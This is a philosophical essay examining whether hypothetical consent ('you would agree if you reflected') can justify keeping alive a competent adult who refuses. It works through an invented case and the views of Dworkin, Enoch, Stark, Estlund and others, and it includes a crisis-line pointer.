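# Hypothetical Consent and the Refusal to Be Kept Alive

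## The argument from "you would agree if you reflected"

Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person has not given but would give under some stated condition, such as being conscious, informed or rational. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient, who cannot object, and political philosophers have used it to explain how a state can have authority over citizens who never agreed to its rule. The appeal is harder to assess when the person is awake and has refused. This happens when an adult says that she wants to die and a doctor, relative, state or AI system keeps her alive, telling her that she would agree to go on living if she reflected.

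The question concerns competent adults whose wish is settled, and it gives no reason to oppose emergency suicide prevention. If you are thinking of suicide, a crisis line or your local emergency services can help you now.

### What consent does

A traveller who is late for a flight asks to borrow a friend's car, and she says yes. Renzo (2022) opens *Defective Normative Powers* with a case like this and uses it to make a point on which philosophers agree. By consenting, the owner waives a right, and taking the car becomes pro tanto permissible, meaning it no longer wrongs her in the way it would have without her consent. It may still be wrong all things considered, for instance if the trip hardly matters and her family badly needs the car. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes consent of this kind as releasing people from duties, in this case the traveller's duty not to take the car.

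The ability to consent is a normative power, meaning that you can change what others may do to you by choosing to change it. Promising is another normative power, but it works the opposite way, turning something a person was free not to do into a duty. Renzo thinks that people have the power to consent because it lets them shape their own lives. A patient could hardly pursue a plan of staying healthy if surgeons could not help her without wronging her. Some philosophers hold that a person consents simply by deciding to, while others hold that she must also communicate the decision or at least try to. On either account, consent is something that the person whose right is at stake actually does at a particular time.

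The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998) gives five conditions for valid consent. The person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent, and act free of coercion and exploitation, and what she agrees to must be something that consent can license (most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, or to let someone kill you). It does not follow that a refusal must meet these conditions too. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues that consent should be hard to give and easy to withdraw, because touching a person without her agreement wrongs her, while leaving her alone after she has agreed usually does not. That asymmetry looks less secure when leaving her alone will result in her death.

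### Not saying yes, and saying no

The phrase "absence of consent" covers both refusing and merely not having agreed. In *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case*, Lillehammer imagines students taking books from his shelf, either without asking him or after he has insisted that they may not borrow them. He grants that the two cases differ ethically but mostly treats them alike, because his subject is people who fall short of full autonomy. For a person who says that she wants to die, this difference is the whole difficulty. An actual refusal is the act of expressing a no to a certain treatment, and someone who has merely not said yes has not done that.

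*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) describes one case in which a person merely fails to consent and another in which a person actively withholds consent. In the first, an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion but cannot consent. In the second, a man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. He and a bystander share no language, there is no time to fetch an interpreter, and the bystander physically holds him back. Although the man withholds consent, it still seems natural to say that the bystander may hold him, since he would have agreed, or changed his route, had he known.

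The bridge case is the best model an intervener has, because the man refuses help that he would accept if he knew the bridge was unsafe. But the model is imperfect. The man doesn't want to fall, and he resists only because he believes the bridge is sound, so correcting that belief would end his refusal. A person who refuses help because she understands that she will die without it has no such mistaken belief for a bystander to correct.

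### Tacit, presumed, prior and subsequent consent

An intervener can confuse hypothetical consent with other, similar kinds. Tacit consent, for example, is actual consent, which a person gives by an act or omission, including silence, that amounts to a choice in a clear and uncoerced situation. Silence does not always amount to such a choice. If Lillehammer lets the students continue their raid for the moment because he is busy putting out a fire elsewhere in the building, he has not given them permission.

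To presume consent is to assume that someone else has consented. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, objects to this idea in the debate over rules that let doctors use the organs of anyone who did not register an objection. Saunders argues that consent is an action, so if a person has not consented, presuming that she has does not change that. Saunders still defends the opt-out rule, arguing that under the right background conditions a failure to object is tacit consent. Neither presumed nor tacit consent can justify overriding a person who objects out loud.

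A person also really gives prior and subsequent consent, just earlier or later than the act. Sun tells a true story that contains both. A woman named Jessica, about to try a canyon swing, told her boyfriend to push her if she could not jump. At the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and she was glad once she was back on the ground. Sun thinks he wronged her, because she had revoked her earlier consent and her later gladness could not restore it.

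Dougherty's *Fickle Consent* defends the related principle that, outside binding contracts, a person's present dissent takes priority over her earlier or later consent, so long as the dissent is "well-formed". What counts as well-formed is disputed. Suppose that a patient agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then, in pain and terror, asks the surgeon to stop. Dougherty finds it plausible that the surgeon may carry on, but Sun does not. Dougherty also discusses Andy Egan's case in which the sirens do not drive Odysseus mad but change what he cares about, so that he now calmly prefers to stay and listen. In a show of hands at a philosophy conference, 27 people thought that the sailors were permitted to keep him tied to the mast, as he had earlier asked. Dougherty shares the intuition of the ten who thought they were not.

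Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that a person can consent to an act after it has happened. He takes consent to rest on an attitude of not minding, by which a person gives up her claim to compensation, and sees no reason why she could not adopt that attitude later. He distinguishes this from gratitude. If a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside, the owner can be glad of the prank and still demand payment for her ruined things. Sun replies with the case of a surgeon who repairs a patient's broken nose and, against the patient's clear instructions, also improves its looks. The patient loves the result and presses no charges, yet the surgeon has seriously wronged him. The criminal law is closer to Sun's view here. According to *It's Good to Be Autonomous*, it gives limited recognition to irrevocable prior consent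 and none to retrospective consent.

Hypothetical consent can be harder to verify than subsequent consent. A prediction that a person will later approve turns out to be true or false, but a claim that she would agree if she reflected may never be tested, because she may never reflect.

### Under what condition would she agree?

Anyone who appeals to hypothetical consent has to name the condition under which the person would say yes. Five are common:

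- If someone asked her. A friend borrows a pen that its absent owner would have lent.
- If she were conscious. A doctor gives a transfusion to a patient who would have accepted it.
- If she were informed. A bystander holds back a man who does not know that the bridge is unstable.
- If she were rational. A state claims authority over a citizen who would have accepted it had he reasoned well.
- If she reflected fully. An intervener keeps someone alive who, he says, would choose life after enough thought.

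Even the mildest of these needs care. Enoch cites Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the appeals differently, by whose agreement is imagined and what prevents it. Dispositional consent is what real people, such as an unconscious patient, would have agreed to had they been able. Counterfactual consent is what they could or would have agreed to had someone pressed them for an answer, and ideal consent is what fully rational people would agree to. On this view, only dispositional consent can justify an arrangement by consent, and appeals to the other two are attempts to show that the arrangement is best, or at least acceptable, whatever anyone consents to.

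Enoch leaves more room for hypothetical consent than that, but he too suspects that "had he been rational" may change the question from whether a person would consent to what reasons there are for consenting. "If she reflected fully" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that this woman, with her own values, thinks for longer, or that she thinks until she gets the right answer, in which case someone else's view of the right answer has replaced hers.

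### Mara

An invented case helps keep these distinctions clear. Mara is 150 years old and lives in a world where medicine can halt aging. She is healthy and well informed about her choices. Doctors have looked for treatable depression and found none. For ten years she has consistently said that she wants to die. She never asked anyone in advance to keep her alive if she later wanted to die. A guardian with power over her keeps her alive anyway, on the grounds that she would choose to live if she reflected.

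Mara's guardian claims to be following her own will, as it would be if she had thought enough. He does not argue that life is good for her whether or not she would ever agree, though Dougherty allows that considerations of welfare can sometimes outweigh even well-formed dissent. Mara's good health removes the most familiar ground for a wish to die. The technology also makes an error in either direction more serious, because a mistaken death could deprive her of centuries of life and a mistaken rescue could last as long.

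The unconscious patient cannot say what she wants, so her doctor guesses, and she can confirm or correct the guess when she wakes. Mara's case is different because she answers whenever her guardian asks, and his guess contradicts her answer.

A person in a sudden crisis is closer to Mara, because she may well refuse help. Sun describes a woman who, in a calm period, asks her family to get her treatment if she ever comes close to killing herself, and to have her committed to hospital over her protests if necessary. When the crisis comes, her family commits her even though she begs them not to. Sun thinks that people can always revoke consent to what others do to their bodies, but still holds that people in such a state should receive care, involuntarily if need be. Sun also thinks it matters morally that the family feels awful afterwards. Mara made no such request, and she is not in a temporary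 state after which her guardian would stop intervening. Soft paternalism allows others to stop a person for her own good only if her choice is not voluntary, or until they know whether it is, so it easily justifies intervening in the crisis. If Mara's choice is as voluntary as it appears, her guardian needs either hard paternalism, which permits stopping even an informed and voluntary choice, or an argument that she has in some sense agreed.

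### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the guardian's argument runs as follows.

1. After reflection, Mara would agree to her guardian's keeping her alive.
2. That imagined agreement has the permissive force of consent: it can make permissible what would otherwise wrong her.
3. Its force outweighs her actual refusal.
4. The guardian knows that premise 1 is true.

Therefore the guardian may keep Mara alive.

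Premise 1 is open to doubt because there may be no single answer to what Mara would decide on reflection, and even if there is one, it is unclear why it should be life. Premise 2 faces Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all, not even a weak one. Premise 3 raises a problem of authority, since Mara has already used her power to decide and the guardian wants to override her refusal with consent she never gave. Premise 4 is hard to support because nobody can observe what Mara would decide after reflecting, and what she actually says suggests the opposite.

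The premises are also hard to defend together. The guardian can make premise 1 safer by demanding more of "reflection". He could even refuse to count any thinking as reflection unless it ends in a choice to live. Premise 1 would then be true by definition, but premise 2 would lose its support, because the agreement would no longer be Mara's in any sense that could release others from what they owe her. If he instead keeps reflection modest, such as a few months of unhurried thought with all the facts, the agreement would be recognisably hers, but premise 1 would be doubtful, because Mara has already had ten years to reflect.

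## Ronald Dworkin's objection to hypothetical agreements

The best-known attack on premise 2, the claim that Mara's imagined agreement has the permissive force of consent, comes from political philosophy. John Rawls imagined people in an "original position", who must choose principles of justice for their society while temporarily ignorant of their own talents, tastes and convictions. He argued that rational, self-interested people in this position would choose the greatest liberty for each person compatible with the same liberty for all, and would allow inequalities of wealth or power only where these benefit the worst-off. Many critics doubted that people would choose these principles. In his 1973 article *The Original Position*, Dworkin assumes for the sake of argument that they would, and asks why this should matter to people who never made the choice.

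Dworkin begins with real contracts. If a group agrees in advance to settle its disputes in a certain way, the agreement is itself a reason to settle them that way, apart from the members' reasons for making it. Someone who signs a contract usually thinks it serves his interests. If he is wrong, his interests give him no reason to keep to it, but the fact that he signed is still a strong reason why it is fair to hold him to it.

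Nothing like this is true of a contract he would have signed but did not. The reasons he would have had for signing may also be good reasons to apply the terms to him, but the fact that he would have signed adds nothing to those reasons. Dworkin concludes that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

### The short deck and the painting

Dworkin's first illustration is a poker game in which two players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player could say that his opponent would certainly have agreed to this solution if someone had raised the possibility of a short deck before the game. Dworkin thinks the first player has a fair point, that the solution is so sensible that only someone with money at stake in the hand could object to it. But the player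 could have made that point without mentioning agreement. If his opponent can show that the solution is not fair, the claim that he would have agreed to it gives him nothing further to answer.

In a variation on the case, the imagined agreement does not even suggest a good argument. Suppose the opponent would have accepted the rule only because he badly wanted to play and the first player would have insisted on it. If he had actually agreed, he would have been bound, because insisting on a rule before a game is not duress. But nobody raised the matter, so he can admit that he would have given in and was lucky not to be asked, without being bound by the rule. Any weight a hypothetical agreement has depends entirely on why the person would have made it, whereas an actual agreement can bind someone who made it for a poor reason.

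Mara's guardian faces the same question about motive. After another year of conversations with him, Mara might agree to live because she had found something new to care about, or because she was tired of arguing. If she actually agreed out of weariness, her consent might still change what he is permitted to do, provided the pressure had not made it invalid. But a prediction that she would agree out of weariness gives him no reason to keep her alive now.

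Brudney (1991), in *Hypothetical consent and moral force*, is equally critical of writers in law and economics, who use economic reasoning to assess legal rules. He argues that their appeals to hypothetical consent have no moral force, but he also uses the work of Rawls and T. M. Scanlon to examine when such an appeal would have some.

In Dworkin's second illustration, the owner of a painting does not know on Monday what it is worth and would have accepted $100 for it. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin explains this by distinguishing antecedent interest, which is the best bet given what a person knows at the time, from actual interest, which is what turns out best. Before a race, selling a betting ticket on an outsider for twice what he paid might be in the holder's antecedent interest, but that does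 not make it fair to take the ticket for the same sum when the horse is about to win.

The painting example provides a reply to one argument a guardian might make, that Mara, if asked at 40, would have agreed that nobody should ever let her die. At 40 she did not know what it is like to have lived for 150 years, and now she does. It would be unfair to hold her to a choice she never made and would have made only because she knew less.

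Her guardian, by contrast, appeals to a Mara who has reflected more than the real one, so a different sale tests his argument better. Suppose an owner refuses $100 for a painting because he believes it is an old master. A dealer knows it is a copy worth $20, and that the owner would sell at once if he learned this. It still seems wrong for the dealer to take the painting and leave $100. He should tell the owner what he knows and ask again. At the unstable bridge there is no time to do that, which is why the bystander may hold the man back until someone can explain the danger. Mara's guardian has had ten years to tell her whatever he thinks she has missed. He may reply that she has the facts but hasn't thought enough about them, and that he cannot do her thinking for her. That is true, but he can ask her to think again and tell him what she concludes.

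### The unconscious man

Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. He imagines a doctor who gives a transfusion to an unconscious, bleeding man, with every reason to think the man would consent if he were awake. The man later condemns the doctor, perhaps because of a religious conversion. Dworkin thinks the man's hypothetical consent is still important in justifying what the doctor did. This is a good test because the doctor cannot defend himself by pointing to the man's later approval.

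Dworkin's reason is that the man's will was inclined towards the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor made the decision. The man lost nothing by not being consulted, since he would have said yes.

In *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund helps clarify what it means for a will to be inclined by separating two kinds of hypothetical consent. Attitude-based consent depends on what a particular person would have agreed to, given the beliefs and desires she really has. Standard-based consent depends on what anyone would have agreed to if they had chosen as reason or morality requires. In Estlund's example, a saxophonist who also sings is unconscious. Surgeons can either remove the fingers of his left hand, which would end his career as a saxophonist, or leave a disease to spread until he cannot sing. The attitude-based question is which option he has come close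 enough to choosing, whatever would be best for him. His attitudes matter morally because he would have used them to make the decision himself.

This explains why Dworkin's exception does not extend to Mara. When her guardian decides to keep her alive, her will is inclined towards death. He also cannot say that she loses nothing by not being consulted, because he has consulted her and is disregarding her answer. The bleeding man would only have to be awake to consent, with his beliefs and desires unchanged, whereas Mara would have to change her mind.

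Most people who face a hard decision have desires on both sides, and part of deciding is settling which should prevail. Mara may love her friends and be curious about the next century, and the guardian might point out that these attitudes favour living. But if he treats the desires she decided against as her will, he is making the decision again on her behalf.

### The reasons behind the imagined yes

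Dworkin's point about the poker game contains two objections, which Enoch separates. The first is that consent is a normative power and a power has no effect until someone uses it. Enoch compares relying on hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions. The second is that the reasons for which a person would consent already justify the act, so that the imagined consent is superfluous. Enoch calls his version of this the Transitivity Argument and states it for any moral result that someone might rest on hypothetical consent. For a patient who needs a blood transfusion, it has five steps:

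1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living and her attachment to people and projects.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B holds in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore, the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
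5. Therefore, her hypothetical consent does nothing to justify the transfusion.

Someone could reject step 2 by insisting that the patient would consent for no reason, but Enoch finds this implausible. Out of countless imaginary conditions, we pick ones such as being conscious or informed, presumably because people in those conditions respond better to the reasons they have.

Another worry is that "in virtue of" changes its meaning between the first two steps. A patient might consent because of a superstition, which would explain her consent without justifying anything. Enoch takes this worry seriously but thinks it disappears when the imagined condition is rationality. Someone who would agree to a state's authority if he were rational must have good reasons to agree, and those reasons seem to justify the authority directly.

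Under Dworkin's objection, Mara's guardian must explain why she would choose to live. Suppose he says she would realise how much she would enjoy learning to compose music. If this is a good reason for her to live, it is already a good reason now, and he can give it to her today. It is also a reason about her welfare, so once he uses it to justify keeping her alive, he is no longer arguing from her consent.

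Enoch combines the two objections using a distinction from the political philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Consent matters in a will-based theory because it shows that a person's will is engaged in the right way, and in a reason-based theory because it shows that she has the right kind of reasons. This creates a dilemma for anyone who relies on hypothetical consent. In a will-based theory, Mara's hypothetical consent shows only that her will would have been engaged, and at present it is not. In a reason-based theory, the reasons can justify the act without her consent.

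The guardian's position can look stronger than it is because he can move between these two theories. He can answer the charge that he is imposing his own values by appealing to Mara's will, then respond to her refusal by appealing to her reasons for living. To support premise 2, he needs a single fact about Mara that is closely enough tied to her actual will to count as hers and still holds when she refuses.

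### Whether it matters why she would agree

Enoch accepts the first four steps of the Transitivity Argument but denies that the fifth follows. He compares it with a parallel argument about science. A substance is soluble in water because of its physical structure, but several different structures could make it soluble, so philosophers call solubility "multiply realizable". If solubility explains some biological fact, and any of those structures would have had the same result, then citing the solubility is more informative than citing the particular structure. It would be a mistake to conclude that solubility explains nothing just because something else underlies it.

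Hypothetical consent may be similar. The unconscious patient might have consented because she feared death, obeyed doctors without question, loved life, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may give the transfusion in all of these cases, and roughly only where she would have consented, then what matters is that she would have consented, whatever her reason. Likewise, within limits, a doctor who has a patient's actual consent need not ask why she gave it.

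Enoch supports the reply by comparing this patient with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment against transfusions. He stipulates that survival would be equally good for both. He is not sure it would be wrong to give the second patient blood, but he is sure there is some moral difference between the two. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that if the doctor should withhold blood, it is because surviving in this way would be bad for the believer. Enoch answers that a believer could accept that she would be better off alive and still regard the transfusion as forbidden.

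This example is a good reason to think that hypothetical attitudes sometimes matter in their own right. But Mara's guardian would have trouble relying on it, because the patient's hypothetical attitude in the example counts against saving her life. If an unconscious person's hypothetical refusal matters, a conscious person's actual refusal seems to matter at least as much.

Enoch claims only that his reply leaves room for a theory of when hypothetical consent matters. That theory has to pass its own test, and whether it does depends on the imagined condition. "If informed" seems to pass, because nobody cares why the man at the bridge would have changed his route. "If rational" is more doubtful, because it may turn the question into one about reasons. Enoch adds that this difficulty does not arise if being rational means only choosing effective means to one's own ends. He also thinks his reply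 might be available if what matters is that there are good reasons, whatever they are.

Two questions would show which side of this line "if she reflected" falls on. Suppose the guardian learned that Mara, after reflecting, would choose life only because of a superstition about the afterlife. If that would trouble him, he cares about her reasons and not just about her consent. Suppose instead he learned that she would choose death. If he would keep her alive anyway, he was never relying on her imagined consent. A guardian who would accept her choice in both cases could fairly give Enoch's reply, but he would have shown only that Mara's hypothetical consent counts for something, which is less than premise 2 claims.

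### Justifying without binding

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends Rawls's kind of theory but concedes that hypothetical consent creates no obligations. She calls Dworkin's objection the "standard indictment" and argues that it misses the purpose of these theories, which is to show which principles are legitimate. On her account, real people have reason to adopt the principles that imagined people would choose if they were rational, understood human needs and were not influenced by irrelevant facts.

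On Stark's reading of Rawls, the fact that people in the original position would choose the principles makes those principles just. The imagined choice represents a fair procedure, and whatever a fair procedure produces is fair. So she also denies that the choice only draws attention to principles that are fair on other grounds.

It is a further question whether anyone may force a person to comply. Stark imagines that someone weeds her garden without asking and then demands $25, on the ground that she would have agreed to pay that much. Even if he is right about what she would have agreed to, he has no right to take the money. "Only actual consent sanctions coercion", she writes. She does not mean that a state can never use force without it. Rawls, for example, held that people have a natural duty to support just institutions, and Stark thinks that defenders of hypothetical consent have to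 justify enforcement by some such separate argument. (Rawls's use of the original position to defend some paternalism, as protection against our own irrationality, is a separate argument too.)

The unstable bridge seems to be a counterexample to Stark's claim about coercion, because the bystander uses force on a man who has not agreed to it. But Stark could reply that the man's ignorance, rather than his hypothetical consent, justifies holding him.

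At most, Stark's defence allows Mara's guardian to say that she has reason to go on living, and he is free to try to persuade her of it. It does not allow him to act on that reason by force. Stark makes the same point about medicine. A patient may have good reason to undergo an operation, but if a surgeon performs it against her will, she has not undergone it voluntarily.

### Could the refusal be void?

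Estlund offers a bolder defence, first disputing the claim that underlying reasons make hypothetical consent superfluous. Being a gold-medal gymnast entails that someone is strong, but it does not normally explain her strength. Similarly, background facts may guarantee that a person is under an authority without fully explaining why she is. And even if those facts explain why she ought to consent, the requirement to consent may still explain something further.

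Consent can be void, for instance when someone gives it under duress. Estlund then asks why a refusal could not also be void if it was wrong to refuse. On his theory of "normative consent", a person who wrongly refuses to accept an authority may still come under it, as if she had consented. This would help the guardian a great deal, because if Mara's refusal were void, he would not have to outweigh it.

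But Estlund limits the idea in a way that matters for Mara. He imagines that your dog has settled in a neighbour's yard and the neighbour refuses to let you in to fetch it, purely to frustrate you. The refusal is wrong, but if the dog is safe and will soon move, you may still have to stay out. Sex is a clearer case, because a person who withdraws consent only to anger a partner may be acting wrongly, but the partner must still stop. Estlund suggests that people have a weightier interest in being free from interference than in being free from moral obligations, so a wrongful refusal might not release someone from a duty to obey but might still bar others from imposing on her. He admits that this difference needs a deeper explanation than he gives.

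To use this theory, the guardian would first have to show that Mara has a duty to agree to stay alive. Perhaps she could have one if other people depended on her. Even then, keeping her alive against her will is an imposition on her, and Estlund's examples suggest that a wrongful refusal can remain valid against such an imposition. The guardian also could no longer claim to be following Mara's will. Estlund acknowledges that treating a refusal as void because it was wrong means accepting that what a person wills sometimes makes no moral difference. Enoch adds that this kind of theory is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument, because its hypothetical condition is itself a moral one.

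### Imagined consent as evidence

The guardian could instead make the weaker claim that Mara's imagined agreement is evidence that living is good for her. Enoch compares this use of hypothetical consent to asking "What would Jesus do?" A believer can treat the answer as excellent evidence of the right thing to do without thinking that an act is right because Jesus would do it. The Transitivity Argument does not apply to this use, because evidence can point to something that justifies an act without justifying the act itself.

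Relying on such evidence makes sense only when it is easier to find out what someone would agree to than to consider the underlying reasons directly. That may be true in small matters, as in an example Enoch credits to Dougherty, where someone gently touches a sleeping passenger to wake her at the last stop, plausibly assuming that she would have agreed. It is doubtful that Mara's guardian can find out so easily what she would choose. If he bases his prediction that she would choose life on his belief that life is good for her and that she would see this on reflection, the prediction assumes the judgement it is supposed to support. He would need independent grounds, such as evidence that many people like Mara had changed their minds after further thought, and he would have to weigh them against ten years of testimony from Mara herself, who knows more about her life than he does.

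Even very good evidence would support only a conclusion about Mara's welfare. People can make choices that are bad for them without giving anyone else permission to reverse them. The guardian would need hard paternalism to get from "living would be good for Mara" to "I may keep her alive", and he would have to defend it openly instead of presenting it as a form of her consent.

Hypothetical consent might also make an act less wrong, even if it cannot make it permissible. Enoch observes that people who think boxing is wrong would still say it is less wrong to punch a willing opponent than an unwilling one. Similarly, keeping Mara alive may wrong her less if she would agree on reflection than if she never would. How much less depends on why we wanted her actual consent, just as hypothetical water is useless because we wanted water to quench a thirst. Enoch thinks we want consent partly so that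 people can live by their own deep commitments, which hypothetical consent can sometimes help with, and partly so that they have the last say over their own lives, which it cannot give them.

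## What an explicit refusal adds

Even if Mara's guardian can show that what she would agree to on reflection counts for something, he still has to defend premise 3, that it counts for more than her refusal. To judge that premise, we need to know what an explicit refusal adds to the fact that a person would not agree. Enoch has a set of cases that separates the two.

### Five patients

Two of the five patients are unconscious and come from Enoch's reply to the Transitivity Argument. One would have agreed to a blood transfusion, and the other, a Christian Scientist, would have refused it. A third unconscious patient would have refused because he is anxious about needles. The last two are conscious and refuse, one as a Christian Scientist and the other from anxiety about needles. Enoch is confident about some of these patients and unsure about others.

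| Patient | What the patient says | What the patient would say if awake | May the doctor give blood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | No | (awake) | Unsure |
| Conscious anxious patient | No | (awake) | Unsure, but less troubling than for the conscious believer |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Nothing | No | Unsure |
| Unconscious anxious patient | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Unconscious patient with no objection | Nothing | Yes | Yes |

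The two patients at the bottom of the table would have given opposite answers, yet the doctor may treat both. So what a patient would say if awake cannot by itself determine whether the doctor may treat them.

The unconscious believer and the unconscious anxious man would both have refused the transfusion, but treating the believer is more troubling. Enoch argues that this is because her faith is part of who she takes herself to be, whereas the man may regard his anxiety as something to overcome. Enoch draws on Harry Frankfurt's idea of higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Both patients want to avoid the transfusion, perhaps equally strongly, but the believer also wants to have that desire and to act on it, while the anxious man would rather it did not move him.

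Enoch rejects two explanations of the difference that a guardian might prefer, one based on what each patient would want if rational and the other on how each would feel afterwards. The difference remains even if we stipulate that full rationality would remove the woman's faith as surely as the man's anxiety. It also remains if she would be perfectly content afterwards, since her objection need not be that the transfusion is bad for her.

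The most useful comparison for premise 3 is between the anxious man awake and the same man unconscious. His anxiety and the benefit of the transfusion are the same in both cases. The only difference is that the man refuses when awake, and this is enough to turn a clear case into a doubtful one. Enoch remarks that if the man suddenly lost consciousness, the main problem with giving him blood would be solved. This does not imply that a doctor may sedate him, since the sedation would also be against his will.

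Both conscious patients' refusals count, but overriding the believer's is worse because it is also what Enoch calls an assault on her self.

Enoch also imagines a Christian Scientist who is as committed as any other but, facing death, gives in and asks for the blood. It seems clear to Enoch that the doctor should give it. This may be because the decision belongs to the patient, even when he decides against his deepest commitments. If so, a guardian cannot override Mara's decision simply by appealing to her deepest commitments. But the case isn't decisive, because the man also has very good reasons to go on living, and these may be why the answer seems clear.

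### The last say

Enoch explains these judgements by two reasons for wanting actual consent, both often called autonomy. He calls them nonalienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the last say on matters that are one's own to decide. The two usually go together, but not always, as Enoch (2020) points out in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*. Someone who stops a weak-willed person from acting against her own values may bring her life closer to those values and still violate her sovereignty.

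Suppose Enoch's daughter, worried about his health, will not pass him the salt at dinner. He tells her that he understands the risk, but that it is his body and he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy by taking over a decision that is his, even though she does not threaten his deep commitments or his ability to live by them. Proving that he would have decided differently under other conditions would not help her, because he has already decided.

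Sovereignty can leave some room for interpretation. If a composer seems to have made a slip in her score, a performer who corrects it may be respecting her authority over the piece. But suppose she is present and insists it is not a mistake. The performer can argue with her, or even change the note anyway and say he is being loyal to her deeper musical commitments, but Enoch thinks he cannot plausibly claim to be respecting her sovereignty. Mara's guardian is in the same position. He might have taken one despairing remark as a slip, but she has insisted for ten years that it was not.

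Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent when the concern is nonalienation, but never when it is sovereignty. Sovereignty is the only objection to treating the anxious man while he is awake, and it doesn't apply in the same way once he is unconscious. The believer still has her deep commitment when she is unconscious.

Consent to sex is the clearest case in which sovereignty dominates. No way of finishing the sentence "She said no, but she would have consented if..." can make sex permissible, even if her refusal came from a desire she herself disowns. Enoch does not assume that medicine works the same way. A doctor who forces a transfusion has a powerful and benevolent reason that someone who ignores a refusal of sex lacks. So this example shows that hypothetical consent cannot replace the last say, but not that the last say always prevails when a life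 is at stake.

It also suggests that the guardian would do better to ask whether a reflective Mara would want her actual refusal respected. Enoch imagines asking a person's ideal adviser, roughly a wiser version of herself, whether she should have sex given that she has refused. Very plausibly, the adviser would want the refusal respected. Enoch doubts that we would clearly get the same answer for other intrusions on the body. But premise 1 is that a reflective Mara would agree to her guardian keeping her alive, and showing that she would choose life doesn't establish this. She might choose life and still object to anyone forcing it on the Mara who refuses.

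If Enoch is right, premise 3 fails as a claim about consent. The guardian is not giving Mara the last say, however well he predicts what she would say on reflection. It does not follow that he must let her die. Enoch is not sure whether a doctor may override the conscious anxious patient, or whether the reason to save the conscious believer's life outweighs the reason to respect her autonomy. Something might outweigh a refusal, such as the value of the life saved, but appealing to that value would not be an argument from consent.

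The guardian could try to rescue premise 3 by denying that sovereignty has any value of its own. Enoch leaves open that nonalienation is the basic value and that sovereignty matters only because the two usually go together. The guardian could then say that Mara's last say has no weight in the unusual case where it works against her commitments. The salt case is some evidence against this, because the daughter's behaviour is objectionable even though no deep commitment is at stake. In a later paper, *How nudging upsets autonomy*, Enoch identifies a further value: living by one's commitments because one has had the last say. The life that the guardian imposes on Mara would lack that value, however well he had understood her.

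### Two wishes to die

A woman's wish to die might come in episodes. Between them, she calls the wish a symptom and seeks treatment to be rid of it. During an episode, she refuses help. Her wish resembles the needle anxiety, and someone who intervenes acts in line with what she cares about most. The remaining objection is her refusal, which may have less force if the episode impairs her ability to decide. Others therefore have a strong reason to step in and keep her safe until the episode passes.

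Suppose Mara regards her life as complete and wants to be someone who acts on that judgement. Her wish resembles the believer's faith. Keeping her alive would deny her the final say and also force her to live against her own view of her life, so her guardian faces both objections.

Neither the strength of a wish nor its age shows which kind it is, since someone can be anxious about needles for decades and disown the anxiety throughout. So Mara's ten years of saying the same thing do not prove by themselves that her wish is central to her. That depends on how she regards the wish, and she is the main witness to that. Her guardian could reply that she is deceived about herself and that her real commitments are to her friends and her curiosity, but he would then need a way to tell which of her desires are truly hers. *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires* argues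 that nobody can do this reliably, and that authenticity should therefore not be a condition of valid consent or refusal. A well-founded suspicion that a desire is inauthentic might still oblige a doctor to check again that the patient is competent. Enoch also worries that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments.

### The right against bodily invasion

Sovereignty can be at stake in a matter as minor as the use of a salt cellar, so it may not fully explain what is wrong with forcing treatment on someone. Tarasenko-Struc argues in *Do Suicide Attempters Have a Right Not to Be Stabilized in an Emergency?* that the main wrong is usually bodily invasion, which he defines as crossing the physical boundaries of someone's body, or otherwise entering its interior, without her consent. People have a strong right against this, and in his view they do not give it up by acting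 on a wish to die.

He begins with a patient he calls B, a 75-year-old retired bricklayer with no surviving family or friends. B used to enjoy restoring furniture, but glaucoma and arthritis have made this impossible, and he is severely depressed. After a suicide attempt he wakes in an emergency department, alert, and calmly refuses further treatment. The team believes he has decision-making capacity, meaning he can understand and weigh the decision and communicate a choice. To stabilise him, they would have to operate and continue giving him blood.

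Tarasenko-Struc rejects two simple answers. "Strong suicide interventionism" is the view that clinicians must stabilise every such patient. Its defenders point out that severe depression and physical trauma can impair capacity, that many attempts are impulsive, and that the patient may die while the team tries to find out more. "Strong suicide anti-interventionism" is the view that it is wrong to stabilise any patient who has capacity and refuses. Its defenders ask why a suicidal patient should lose a right that every other capable patient has. Tarasenko-Struc thinks the first view doesn't account for the few cases in which a team knows that a patient is capable and that his wish is settled, while the second gives too much authority to wishes that may be momentary.

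He himself thinks emergency clinicians should generally err on the side of saving the patient, unless she has a valid advance directive against it or four conditions hold: (1) she has capacity; (2) her wish to die is strong, persistent and endorsed on reflection; (3) the wish is a rational response to circumstances that she finds unbearable and that no reasonable treatment or other help is likely to change; and (4) the team has strong evidence of all this, which it can get without endangering her. Stabilising her is then at least prima facie wrong, meaning wrong unless something outweighs the objection.

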